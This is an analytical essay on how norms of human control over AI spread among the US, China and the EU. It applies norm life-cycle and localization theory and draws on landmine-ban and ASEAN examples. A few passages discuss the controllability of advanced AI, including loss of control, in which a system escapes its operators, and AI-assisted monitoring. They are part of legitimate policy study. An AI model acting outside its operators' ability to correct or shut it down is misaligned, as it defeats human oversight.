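# How norms about keeping humans in control of AI spread across rival political systems

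## What "human control of AI" asks for, and of whom

Human control of artificial intelligence is the idea that people should keep the final say over what AI systems do. Governments of very different kinds endorse it. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump at the White House that "AI must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight. Brookings's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a 2026 multilateral AI dialogue that also had human oversight on its agenda.

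People use "human control of AI" for at least four demands: that humans decide on nuclear use and major military operations, that humans control autonomous weapons, that humans oversee automated decisions about people, and that advanced AI systems stay controllable. A government can meet one of these and ignore the rest, so rivals who use the same words may agree on very little. This leaves the questions of which demands have cascaded (states adopted them rapidly once enough others had), which ones governments reframed to suit beliefs they already held, and what helps such a demand survive great-power rivalry.

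### What makes a demand a norm

Political scientists call a shared demand of this kind a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, gave one of the field's most cited definitions: "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, identified three components in such definitions: a sense that someone ought to act, a particular actor, and a specific action. A community also has to share all three, precisely enough that its members could identify a violator. Jurkovich calls "Elections ought to be regulated" a moral principle rather than a norm, because it doesn't specify who should regulate them. It becomes a norm once people expect governments to do it.

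By this test Xi's sentence is a principle. It does not specify who must keep AI under control, when, or what they must do. It is also in the passive voice, which Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, mentions as one way that principles leave duties unassigned. She adds that principles are politically attractive because agreeing on one lets everyone stay vague about who must do what, while a norm invites others to hold a named actor to account.

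A habit has an actor and an action but no "ought". Jurkovich gives the example of American adults who drink coffee in the morning. Nobody shames those who don't. Before computers could do the job, every nuclear launch procedure involved a human because there was no alternative, and that regularity alone was only a habit. Habits can become norms, though, and Finnemore counts repeated behaviour as one of the main ways norms arise.

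Norms are harder to separate from interests, since states often back a norm because it suits them. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, list strategic advantage, general stability and moral values among the reasons. A president who refuses to hand the launch decision to a machine may simply want to keep the power. The difference shows when a state's interests change. It can drop a policy that no longer serves them without explaining why, but if it breaks a norm, it expects disapproval and tends to justify itself. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the reasons the United States gave for still using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to give without an emerging norm against mines.

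Jurkovich is stricter about what counts as evidence of a norm. A government's claim that its own conduct is right is weak evidence, because people also praise acts that nobody regards as obligatory, such as giving to charity. She looks at how others respond when someone fails to comply. The land-mine example probably survives this objection, since Washington was excusing a departure, not advertising a good deed. But the objection is a problem for anyone studying human control of AI, where statements of good intent are common but few violators have been publicly shamed.

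Law is different again, because a law can exist even if nobody believes in it. The United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture, yet in a 2016 Reuters poll that Jurkovich cites, 63 percent of Americans thought torture was often or sometimes justified. She takes this as evidence that the American public has no corresponding norm against torture.

### The documents and how much they bind

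A treaty binds the states that ratify it, except for any provisions they exclude through reservations. Finnemore cites Saudi Arabia's membership of the UN convention on discrimination against women as an example of how little joining a treaty can change. A statute binds people and organisations inside one jurisdiction, where regulators and courts can enforce it. UN General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, although a recorded vote shows which governments are willing to support them publicly.

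Political texts rank below these and have no legal force. A summit declaration is a promise by the governments that endorse it, and it is often vague. Sweijs and Romansky report that critics faulted the call to action from REAIM, a summit on responsible military AI, for never defining "responsible AI". A national strategy sets out one government's plans, which the next government can replace. A readout, a government's own summary of a meeting, is the weakest of these texts. The Chinese readout lists Xi's sentence about human control among his own points, not as a joint commitment. The two sides also agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither has enforcement or verification.

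A political agreement can help establish a norm without being legally binding, so legal force is a poor basis for ranking norms. In 2015 the United States and China reached a political agreement against cyber espionage for commercial gain. Other G20 countries then signed on, and Finnemore argues that a norm began to take shape only at that point, since American advocacy alone had not produced one. Political agreements are also quick to conclude because they don't need ratification by the US Senate. But commitments that are easy to make carry the risk of what Sweijs and Romansky call norm signalling, in which a state professes a norm to improve its reputation and changes nothing in practice.

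### Four norms under one phrase

The table puts each demand into the form that Jurkovich's test requires. States have not agreed on every cell.

| Norm | Who must control | What | When | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear use and major operations | Political leaders and military commanders | The use of nuclear weapons and the launch of major operations | Before the order goes out | An AI system launches, or orders a launch, without a human decision |
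| Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons | Commanders and weapon operators | A weapon's use of force | Disputed: at design, at activation or at each attack | The weapon attacks something that no responsible person chose, foresaw or could have stopped |
| Human oversight of automated decisions | Public bodies and firms, through people they appoint | Decisions that affect a person's rights, money or freedom | While the system is in use, before a decision takes effect | Nobody with the time, information and authority to change the outcome examines it |
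| Controllability of advanced AI | Developers and operators | The AI system itself | From training until retirement | Operators cannot direct, correct or shut down the system, or knowingly run one that they could not |

What the agreement between Trump and Xi requires depends heavily on the meaning of "involved". In a television interview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what the two leaders had agreed in November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" would be launched without a human. Taken literally, "any" would cover a program that reroutes fuel trucks, while the narrower version leaves out nearly everything smaller than a campaign. An officer who merely passes on a machine's recommendation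 is also involved, without deciding much. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

An autonomous weapon usually means one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Even a single drone that kills a single soldier raises the question of human control. A UN group of government experts produced 11 guiding principles in 2019, but Sweijs and Romansky describe slow progress and diverging views among China, Russia and the United States. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding when a human must exercise control. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for tanks over a marked area for an hour exercises control at activation but chooses none of the individual targets.

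Of the four, oversight of automated decisions has the most exact text. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the AI Act's wording, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. It is easy to imagine someone violating these rules, but on Jurkovich's argument, whether Europeans also share the belief behind them is a separate question.

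Controllability concerns the system as a whole rather than any one decision it makes. The feared outcome is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, an account of talks in Shanghai and Beijing, presents layered monitoring and AI-assisted oversight as ways to manage systems that are outgrowing human supervision alone. Human control of the most advanced systems may therefore come to depend partly on other AI systems, which is not what the phrase suggests. Controllability is also the demand closest to a bare principle. A loss of control could be an accident, and a developer has violated the demand only if people agreed beforehand on the developer's obligations.

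### Three hard cases

Suppose an air-defence system detects an incoming object, signals that it will fire, and gives its operator eight seconds to veto. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about eight kilometres in that time, so a longer pause might defeat the system's purpose. Does the chance to veto within eight seconds count as human control?

The AI Act does not apply, because its Article 2(3), which Verfassungsblog quotes in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its criteria are still useful by analogy. Training can teach the operator how the system works and warn them about automation bias, and the button lets them override the system. Only interpreting the output has to happen within the eight seconds, and it is the step most likely to fail. The default makes this worse, since an operator who freezes has in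 effect consented. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that for civilian systems too, a checklist with an item such as "there is a stop button" is easy to apply but may miss the law's aim of reducing risk.

Whether a veto gives someone meaningful control over a defensive system seems to depend on earlier decisions about where and how to use it. On a warship in empty sea, with settings that admit only fast, low objects on a collision course, the commander makes the main decision when switching the system on, and the veto is an additional safeguard. If the same system is placed beside a civilian airport with loose settings, nobody has meaningful control, even with a veto button. The norm about nuclear use and major operations doesn't apply in either case, because firing one interceptor is not a major operation.

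Suppose a welfare official approves every automated refusal of benefits without reading it. This is a fairly clear breach of human oversight, even though the official has full authority to say no. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers such cases in its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, a significant decision counts as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved. Commentary on Chambers, a legal website, adds that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. The refusal therefore still counts as automated despite the official's approval, and the agency owes the claimant the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions. An ICO impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human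 involvement inconsistently.

Article 14 is mainly about how providers design and supply a system. The benefits software might satisfy all of it, with clear explanations and a working override, even if the official never uses them. In that case, the official and the agency are at fault. The case is harder to judge if the official reads each file and agrees every time. This may be automation bias, or the software may be right, and the approval rate alone is not enough to tell which. The system is easily controllable, since it does what the agency wants and anyone in the office could turn it off.

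The last case is a powerful model that its maker can switch off only when the state orders it. If engineers see the model behaving dangerously, they have to wait for a ministry to act. This arrangement fails if controllability means that the operators can correct and stop the system themselves, though a government could say in good faith that the model is under human control because humans hold a shutdown mechanism. Whether this is a breach depends largely on how long the ministry takes to respond. For most failures, a wait of a minute is tolerable but a wait of a weekend is not. The ministry might also withhold the order because it likes what the model is doing.

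### Control by a person, by the state, by humanity

A single document can meet one norm and breach another. For example, a national AI law could require a working shutdown mechanism in every large model but let agencies refuse benefits with no human review. It would satisfy controllability and breach human oversight. Real texts more often fail to meet a norm by omission. The AI Act sets out oversight of civilian systems in detail but does not cover purely military ones, and the Trump-Xi understanding, in Bessent's narrower wording, would permit a drone that picks its own targets in a border skirmish.

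"Human" can refer to three different holders of control. Human oversight puts a person with real authority between a claimant and a machine, often one that belongs to the state. The norm on nuclear use keeps authority with a state's leaders and gives citizens no say. People who talk about keeping advanced AI under control often invoke humanity, but humanity has no institution that can exercise this control, so in practice a company or a government exercises it and says that it acts for everyone. These forms of control can conflict. A state with perfect control over its AI systems could use them to decide millions of cases that no person ever reads, and people in other countries would have no say over a model that endangered them too. Governments also differ over what control should protect. Lonergan observes that China views the security risks of AI partly in terms of regime and party security,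 as well as international security.

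## How researchers explain the spread of norms

Governments that want such different things from control can still end up using the same phrase. Pressure from other states may have led them to accept a common standard, or their own officials may have rewritten a foreign idea to suit their needs. International relations scholars have a theory for each possibility. The norm life cycle (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998) explains why many states sometimes adopt a norm within a few years. Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) focuses more on what happens to a norm when it arrives somewhere new, a process he calls localization.

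### The norm life cycle

A norm begins with what Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, individuals or groups that campaign for a new standard of behaviour. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Army commanders at the time treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Dunant's group had to persuade them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

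Persuasion is the main tool during this first stage, emergence. Much of it is framing, which means naming and describing an issue so that people come to see a normal practice as wrong. For example, opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while people called the practice "female circumcision". Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain most entrepreneurs' motives without empathy, altruism or belief in the cause, though some campaigners are also rethinking their own interests. Suffragists first had to convince most women that they would gain from the vote. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. They may build one or use a body with a wider agenda, such as the World Bank, where economists resisted anti-poverty norms because they couldn't quantify many of the costs and benefits.

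Once enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the cascade begins. Other states then adopt it faster, many without a campaign at home. This happens through socialization, in which governments, activists and international organisations praise states that conform and criticise those that don't, sometimes adding sanctions or rewards. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that states give in because they want legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Legitimacy abroad helps a government at home, since citizens judge their rulers partly by what other countries say about them. Conformity shows that a state belongs. Esteem matters to leaders personally, because they want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. A government could act on any of these motives without believing the norm is right.

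Women's suffrage shows how the spread of a norm can speed up. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights, and 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate, and domestic pressure was no longer necessary. Some of the increase may only reflect the founding of new countries, which had to write voting rules anyway, but this does less to explain the reduced need for domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland went first, and the strongest powers, the United States and Britain, followed ten to twenty years later.

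In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote or whether armies may shoot medics. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this mostly to habit and to the professions, which train their members to value some things above others and supply the staff of the ministries that make policy. An internalized norm is hard to detect because nobody argues about it. The lack of argument is weak evidence on its own, since people also don't argue about questions that have never occurred to them.

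Many norms never reach a tipping point. Temperance didn't, although its movement shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink, drawing on work by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, give one possible reason: norms spread best across cultures if they protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause, or if they demand equality before the law. The political scientist Richard Price doubted that a norm's content could explain so much. He argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, and that the ban on them owed a good deal to an older prohibition on poison. Other researchers expect clear, specific norms to have more effect than ambiguous ones, but clear norms may also be harder to agree on, given the political appeal of vagueness that Finnemore describes.

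### Landmines and the tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively propose two conditions for a norm to reach its tipping point. This rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and the adopters have to include some critical states, without which the norm would fail to achieve its purpose. A country that neither makes nor uses landmines, for example, isn't critical to a ban on them. States can also be critical because of their moral standing.

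In May 1997 some 60 states, about a third of the total, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. Britain and France, which both produced mines, came out in favour in the middle of that year. South Africa under Nelson Mandela was already an influential supporter, especially among other African states. Then, on 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). (Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that 124 states ratified it that month. As Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, relate, 122 signed, and the treaty entered into force in 1999.)

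These numbers fit the theory well, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Many states sign a treaty at its signing conference, so some of the jump from 60 to 122 reflects the timing of the conference. Researchers also identified the threshold in hindsight, from campaigns that had already succeeded, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict it. The one-third figure is more useful as a caution against announcing a cascade too early than as a point at which to expect one.

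The condition about critical states is also hard to define. If Britain and France were critical because they made mines, then the United States, Russia and China surely were as well, and none of those three joined the ban. Finnemore and Sikkink reply that a cascade needs only some of the critical states, and they note that the landmine cascade went ahead after the United States refused to join. Partial support is enough for landmines because a ban prevents injuries wherever states observe it, whatever other states do. It would work much less well for a norm whose purpose fails as soon as one powerful state ignores it.

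The mine ban appears to have influenced at least one government outside it. For decades the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the banned types until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). A sceptic could answer that the United States fought few wars in which it needed such mines. Membership of the treaty had reached 166 by December 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025).

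By then five members had given notice of withdrawal: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. All five had joined the treaty fairly late. Delval and Rogers date Lithuania's ratification to 2003, Estonia's accession to 2004, Latvia's to 2005 and Finland's ratification to 2012, with Poland after that. States that join during a cascade, under pressure from their peers, may be the first to leave when the norm becomes a burden, but all five also border Russia, which explains their departure at least as well.

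### Localization

Acharya thought that much of this research treated universal norms as good and local beliefs as bad, saw outsiders as the teachers, and assumed that anyone who resisted was wrong. He wanted to know why people in a particular place accept some foreign norms and reject others, and he started from the work of historians of Southeast Asia.

The Dutch historian Jacob van Leur argued that Southeast Asian rulers sought out Indian ideas about kingship because an association with the universal sovereign of Hindu tradition raised a king's standing. Earlier historians had supposed that conquerors or merchants brought these ideas to the region, and later scholars thought van Leur overstated the local initiative. The rulers kept their older belief that a king had an innate spiritual energy. Thais likewise kept worshipping local spirits after Buddhism arrived, and placed Buddhist deities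 alongside the spirits in their shrines.

Acharya uses "localization" to describe how local actors actively reconstruct a foreign norm to fit the beliefs and practices they already hold. He calls those existing beliefs the cognitive prior. Local actors may frame the new norm so that it looks homegrown. They may graft it onto an accepted norm on a similar subject, as campaigners against chemical weapons did with the prohibition of poison. They may also prune it by cutting the parts that don't fit. Outsiders often do some framing and grafting too, but in localization, local actors do most of the adapting and change the norm's content as well as its presentation.

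People normally resist a foreign norm at first, because they doubt that it applies to them or fear that it will undermine institutions they value. Acharya expects this resistance to ease only if some of them begin to think that the norm could make those institutions stronger. For that to happen, much of the existing domestic order must still command respect while some of it looks inadequate.

Local advocates, whom Acharya calls insider proponents, then take up the idea. They need credibility with their own audience and must not look like agents of a foreign power. It helps if their society sees itself as unique, since such societies tend to be used to reworking foreign ideas. The advocates then adapt the foreign norm through grafting and pruning, and local practice may change along with it. If all goes well, new institutions appear that clearly show local influence, and the older local beliefs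 gain recognition abroad through their link to the foreign norm. Acharya calls this last phase amplification and "universalization".

Whether a new norm takes hold depends a great deal on what people already think of the belief it challenges. Chinese reformers around the turn of the twentieth century wanted to improve women's status as part of strengthening the nation, so foot-binding was already losing support when the campaign against it helped to end it. In 1930s Kenya, the campaign against female circumcision failed when it met opposition from nationalists who saw the practice as part of their identity. Acharya, who takes both examples from Keck and Sikkink, expects localization in cases between these two, where people regard their existing approach as sound but no longer sufficient.

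### Two proposals to ASEAN

His own evidence comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded in 1967. In the 1990s, ASEAN had to respond to two foreign norms and treated them very differently.

One was common security, an idea from a 1982 commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Asian officials associated it with the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, where the Cold War blocs met to negotiate. Acharya breaks it into four parts. States should stop relying on a balance of power, include their adversaries in security talks, and reassure each other through arms control and confidence-building measures, such as letting observers attend military exercises. They should also treat domestic affairs as connected to international security, which in Europe brought human rights into the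 discussion. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed something similar for the Asia-Pacific.

ASEAN's members were wary. They had avoided military cooperation, declared a policy of keeping outside powers out of the region (the Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality), and preferred informal consensus to binding obligations. Indonesia's former foreign minister Ali Alatas later told Acharya, "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia."

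ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian think tanks, worked with Western scholars to help turn common security into "cooperative security", which kept the inclusive talks and the rejection of deterrence but dropped the legal obligations and the link to domestic politics. The new version fit existing ideas in the region. ASEAN had already declined to become a military alliance, and Indonesia had been promoting a doctrine of "regional resilience" since the 1970s. This led to the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 and included the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Its confidence-building measures were voluntary, and its annual ministerial meetings took place only in ASEAN countries. A concept paper replaced "conflict resolution" with "elaboration of approaches to conflicts" because the usual term sounded too Western and intrusive.

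The other norm was humanitarian intervention, the idea that outsiders may sometimes act inside a state to protect its people. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed a related but much milder policy called "flexible engagement", which would let members comment openly on one another's domestic problems when these affected their neighbours. He had already left out coercion and sanctions, and Thai officials had replaced an earlier name, "constructive intervention", because it sounded too radical.

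The proposal still failed. It challenged noninterference, ASEAN's highest norm, which Singapore's foreign minister credited with preventing any military conflict between members. Pitsuwan's colleagues saw him as promoting a Western agenda, and they saw Malaysia's Anwar Ibrahim, who had suggested a similar plan, the same way. They also feared that China would object and that the new Forum would suffer. Pitsuwan dropped the term in July 1998. ASEAN did create an informal process for monitoring its members' economies and a "Troika" of ministers for political crises, but it told the Troika to stay out of members' internal affairs, and the Troika still existed only on paper when Acharya was writing.

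He tells the two outcomes apart by looking for institutional change. A localized norm should give an existing organisation new tasks, members or instruments while leaving its main goals and arrangements in place. Cooperative security did this by making security a formal part of ASEAN's business and producing a new organisation modelled on ASEAN, while noninterference remained the top principle. Flexible engagement produced two weak instruments and no new purpose.

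Power apparently does not explain the difference, because the great powers preferred the opposite outcomes. Washington at first opposed a regional security forum, fearing that it would undermine American alliances, while Western governments wanted ASEAN to take a harder line on Burma's military rulers. This is Acharya's best evidence. His answer to a rival explanation based on domestic politics is weaker. Authoritarian members had good reason to refuse scrutiny, whatever they believed about sovereignty. Acharya replies that noninterference already incorporated those interests, and that democratic Thailand and the Philippines kept to the consensus against their own preferences. Their loyalty suggests that group norms had some influence. But rulers would have opposed Pitsuwan in the same way whether they sincerely valued noninterference or merely wanted to avoid criticism.

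Cooperative security had a discredited local norm to replace, a respected regional network behind it, ideas to graft onto and the promise of prestige. Flexible engagement had none of these, so comparing the two cases can't show which of them mattered most.

### Rules that weaker states write themselves

In localization, local actors respond to a foreign norm. Acharya later added the concept of norm subsidiarity, in which weaker states write their own rules to preserve their autonomy from powerful states that dominate, neglect or abuse them. The main example in *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011) is the 1955 conference at Bandung in Indonesia. India's Jawaharlal Nehru led Third World leaders there in arguing against joining Cold War alliances, particularly the American-backed Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. Acharya finds similar behaviour in Latin America, the Middle East and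 Africa.

Localization and subsidiarity can occur in the same document, and a government's motive distinguishes them better than the text does. A government is localizing when it accepts an imported norm and fits it to local beliefs, even if little of the original wording survives. It is practicing subsidiarity when it thinks powerful states have ignored it or are breaking their own rules and writes a rule in response, even if it borrows every phrase.

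### Adoption, rejection and the outcomes between them

| Outcome | What local actors do with the foreign norm | What happens to their own norm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Accept it largely as it stands | It was already compatible, or it adjusts | Women's suffrage in countries that had no domestic campaign |
| Localization | Rework it but keep its core | It survives, perhaps with changes | Cooperative security in ASEAN |
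| Rejection | Refuse it | It stays as it was | Flexible engagement in ASEAN |
| Displacement | Accept it in place of their own | It disappears | The end of foot-binding in China |
| Decoupling | Endorse it in words | Practice goes on as before | ASEAN's Troika, more or less |

A real episode can fit more than one of these rows. Cooperative security was a localized norm, but it also displaced ASEAN's policy of keeping outside powers at a distance. Acharya thinks localization can end in displacement after many years, once people have grown used to the foreign idea and resist it less. He also distinguishes localization from adaptation, which may be tactical and partly forced. Because localization is voluntary, he expects it to last longer.

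Localization and decoupling are the two concepts most likely to be confused. Researchers identify localization by comparing the foreign text with the local one, and decoupling by comparing the local text with what the government does. A government that rewrites a norm thoroughly and then follows its own version has localized it, even if foreigners dislike the result. If it copies the foreign text word for word and ignores it, that is decoupling. A government can also do both by rewriting the norm and then breaking the rewritten version. Even a careful comparison of official documents can't rule out decoupling.

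### Objections and replies

Both theories have attracted criticism. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that the life cycle gives people too small a role after the first stage. Norm entrepreneurs act only in that stage, although a state or a president can be an entrepreneur too. Domestic politics also matters less in the model as the norm spreads. By the last stage, the model assumes that the norm has a fixed meaning and that everyone has absorbed it, which critics call the "stability assumption".

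Their best illustration is the responsibility to protect, a doctrine about when the world should act to save a population that its own government fails to protect. In 2008 Myanmar's rulers restricted foreign aid after Cyclone Nargis. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested that the UN Security Council use the doctrine to authorise help without the government's consent. Most other governments disagreed, and the UN's own special adviser on the doctrine called this a misapplication. France had understood the protection of people more broadly since the 1980s, so Kouchner was applying the norm as France saw it, not attacking it. The difference became obvious only when a case came up. Until then, a count of the states that endorsed the doctrine would have shown agreement.

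García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, goes after the last stage. Drawing on Wiener's theory of contestation, she redefines an internalized norm as one that has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation among the people it concerns. People can meet all of that and still argue about how the norm applies, and they can still break it. Her test case is the prohibition of torture, which she uses to compare her definition with the original. She also adds a fourth stage, regression, for norms that become obsolete, change or give way to others. (Which kinds of dispute weaken a norm is a matter for the later section on great-power rivalry.)

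Finnemore and Sikkink's model is less open to this criticism than the standard summary suggests. They wrote that completing the cycle is not inevitable, that norms vary in strength, and that domestic institutions filter every international norm. They also insisted on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But they say little about norms that gain wide acceptance and then lose ground, and the five departures from the landmine treaty are an example of this. García Iommi's version repairs this weakness and keeps the rest of the cycle, which makes it easy to accept.

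Localization has nearly the opposite problem, because it can explain too many outcomes. If a government accepts half of a norm, an analyst can say that it pruned the rest, and can say the same if the government removes the norm's substance. If analysts describe every departure from a norm as adaptation, they can never conclude that the norm failed to spread.

Acharya has a partial answer. Pruning must leave the norm's "core attributes" intact, and he does call flexible engagement a failure. But he doesn't say who decides what the core is, which matters even in the case he presents as a success. Of the four parts of common security, ASEAN kept two, made a third voluntary and cut the fourth. Someone who saw the link between human rights and security as the whole point of the European version could reasonably say that ASEAN rejected it. The best protection is to write down the core before looking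 at any local version. For the four norms in this study, the descriptions of a breach in the first section's table can serve that purpose. A local text that permits what the table counts as a breach goes beyond pruning.

### Two tests

The life cycle yields a cascade test with four questions.

1. How many states have adopted the norm, and out of how many that could breach it?
2. Do the adopters include critical states, whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose?
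3. Have governments adopted it without any demand at home?
4. When a state breaches it, does the government excuse itself or defend what it did?

The first question includes its second half because states can make promises that require them to give up nothing. If only a handful of states can do what a norm forbids, another 150 signatures are weak evidence of whether the norm has any force. To answer the third question, a researcher has to look for domestic campaigns and find none, which is slow work and never quite conclusive.

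The fourth question needs the most judgement. A state that offers an excuse accepts the rule but claims special circumstances, while a state that offers a defence denies that the rule is right or that it applies. *Beyond internalization*, a study of alternative endings to the norm life cycle, similarly distinguishes agreement on justifications from agreement on actions. It argues that states that share a justification recognise the norm even when they disagree about what it allows. States that agree only on an action may each have an unrelated reason for it.

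The landmine treaty now provides several kinds of examples. Global Rift reports that Ukraine said in 2025 it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. That is an excuse, because it implies the ban will apply again later. The other members answered that the treaty allows no suspension. The five states that withdrew also pointed to Russia and did not argue that mines are acceptable everywhere. But Abramson adds that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines, which looks more permanent than an emergency measure. The new American policy comes closest to a defence. A December 2025 directive from Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, allows American forces to deploy mines without geographic restriction, so Washington no longer needs to explain, as it used to, why Korea had to be an exception.

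Jurkovich would insist that reactions to a breach are also evidence. The treaty's members formally expressed "regret" at the withdrawals. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020. The norm against landmines would therefore still pass the cascade test on the number of states, pass only partly on critical states, and do worse on breaches than it would have ten years ago.

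The localization test also has four questions.

1. What did local actors keep from the foreign norm?
2. What did they cut?
3. What did they add?
4. Which prior belief explains these changes?

When ASEAN's members adopted cooperative security, they kept inclusive talks and the rejection of deterrence. They cut binding obligations and any scrutiny of domestic politics, and added their own leadership and their informal way of working. Noninterference and the preference for consensus explain nearly all of these choices.

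The last question matters most, but it is open to abuse because an analyst can nearly always find some tradition that seems to match. The belief should therefore appear in documents from before the foreign norm arrived, as noninterference did in ASEAN's case. It should also explain why local actors cut one part of the norm and kept another, which a general appeal to "Asian values" or "European values" cannot do. If no earlier belief meets both conditions, a simpler explanation, such as bargaining or a government's convenience, is probably better.

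## What human control means in Chinese, EU and US official language

China, the European Union and the United States each have a stock phrase for the AI they want. Chinese officials ask for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". EU officials want "human-centric" AI, subject to "human agency and oversight". American officials wrote "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in 2023, but by June 2026 they wanted national-security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which resembles the Chinese phrase. Whether the resemblance means anything depends on where each phrase came from and who is supposed to have control.

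### China: *anquan*, *kekao*, *kekong*

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the cabinet promises to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The three Chinese adjectives are *anquan* (安全), *kekao* (可靠) and *kekong* (可控). Later in the plan, the translators render *anquan* as "secure" in the phrase "secure and controllable". The word covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from enemies, so a translator has to pick one. It has a political side even where "safe" makes it sound like an engineering term, because the risks listed just before that passage include effects on economic security and social stability as well as on jobs and privacy.

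The plan also uses two words for control. *Kekong* describes a technology that someone can control. *Guankong* (管控), which appears in the goal of "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025, suggests supervision by an authority.

Chinese officials applied *kekong* to information technology before they applied it to AI. In September 2014, the year after Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies used American technology firms, China's banking regulator told banks to adopt *anquan kekong* information technology and set a target of 75 percent by 2019. The National Security Law of 2015 set the same requirement for core network technology and critical infrastructure. Officials worried that a foreign supplier or its government could spy through the equipment, tamper with it or cut it off. A related slogan, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), joins "controllable" to "self-reliant".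 The 2017 plan reflected the same concern and said that China lacked major results of its own in high-end chips, core algorithms and key equipment. A Chinese official could reasonably read "controllable" applications as a demand for domestic suppliers rather than for machines that obey people.

An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology added a second meaning. Its *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) include *anquan kekong* among eight principles, explaining that AI systems should be transparent, explainable and reliable, and eventually auditable and traceable. Most of these requirements resemble those in European or American lists. The committee also repeated the 2017 goal of assessment and *guankong*. Its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) then explicitly gave control to humans. Under these norms,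 people may choose whether to accept an AI service, and may leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. AI must always remain under human control.

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeats that last clause word for word in Chinese. The language in his sentence to Trump at the White House in 2026 therefore goes back at least five years in China. The 2023 version didn't describe a violation, but it was more precise because it told the organisations that develop AI to keep it under human control, while the 2026 sentence names no one. Much of the initiative is about states. It calls on AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty, and it opposes forming exclusive blocs or maliciously cutting AI supply chains. Beijing has since developed the technical side in its AI Safety Governance Framework.

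The Chinese idea of human control has two sources. The older one fails the localization test, because Chinese officials were using *kekong* for computers before any foreign norm about AI arrived. The newer one may well pass, because the committee adapted a foreign model. It kept explainability, traceability and the power to stop a system, all familiar from foreign ethics lists, but left out any independent body to which a citizen could complain about the state's own systems. It also added harmony, and Xi's initiative added sovereignty.

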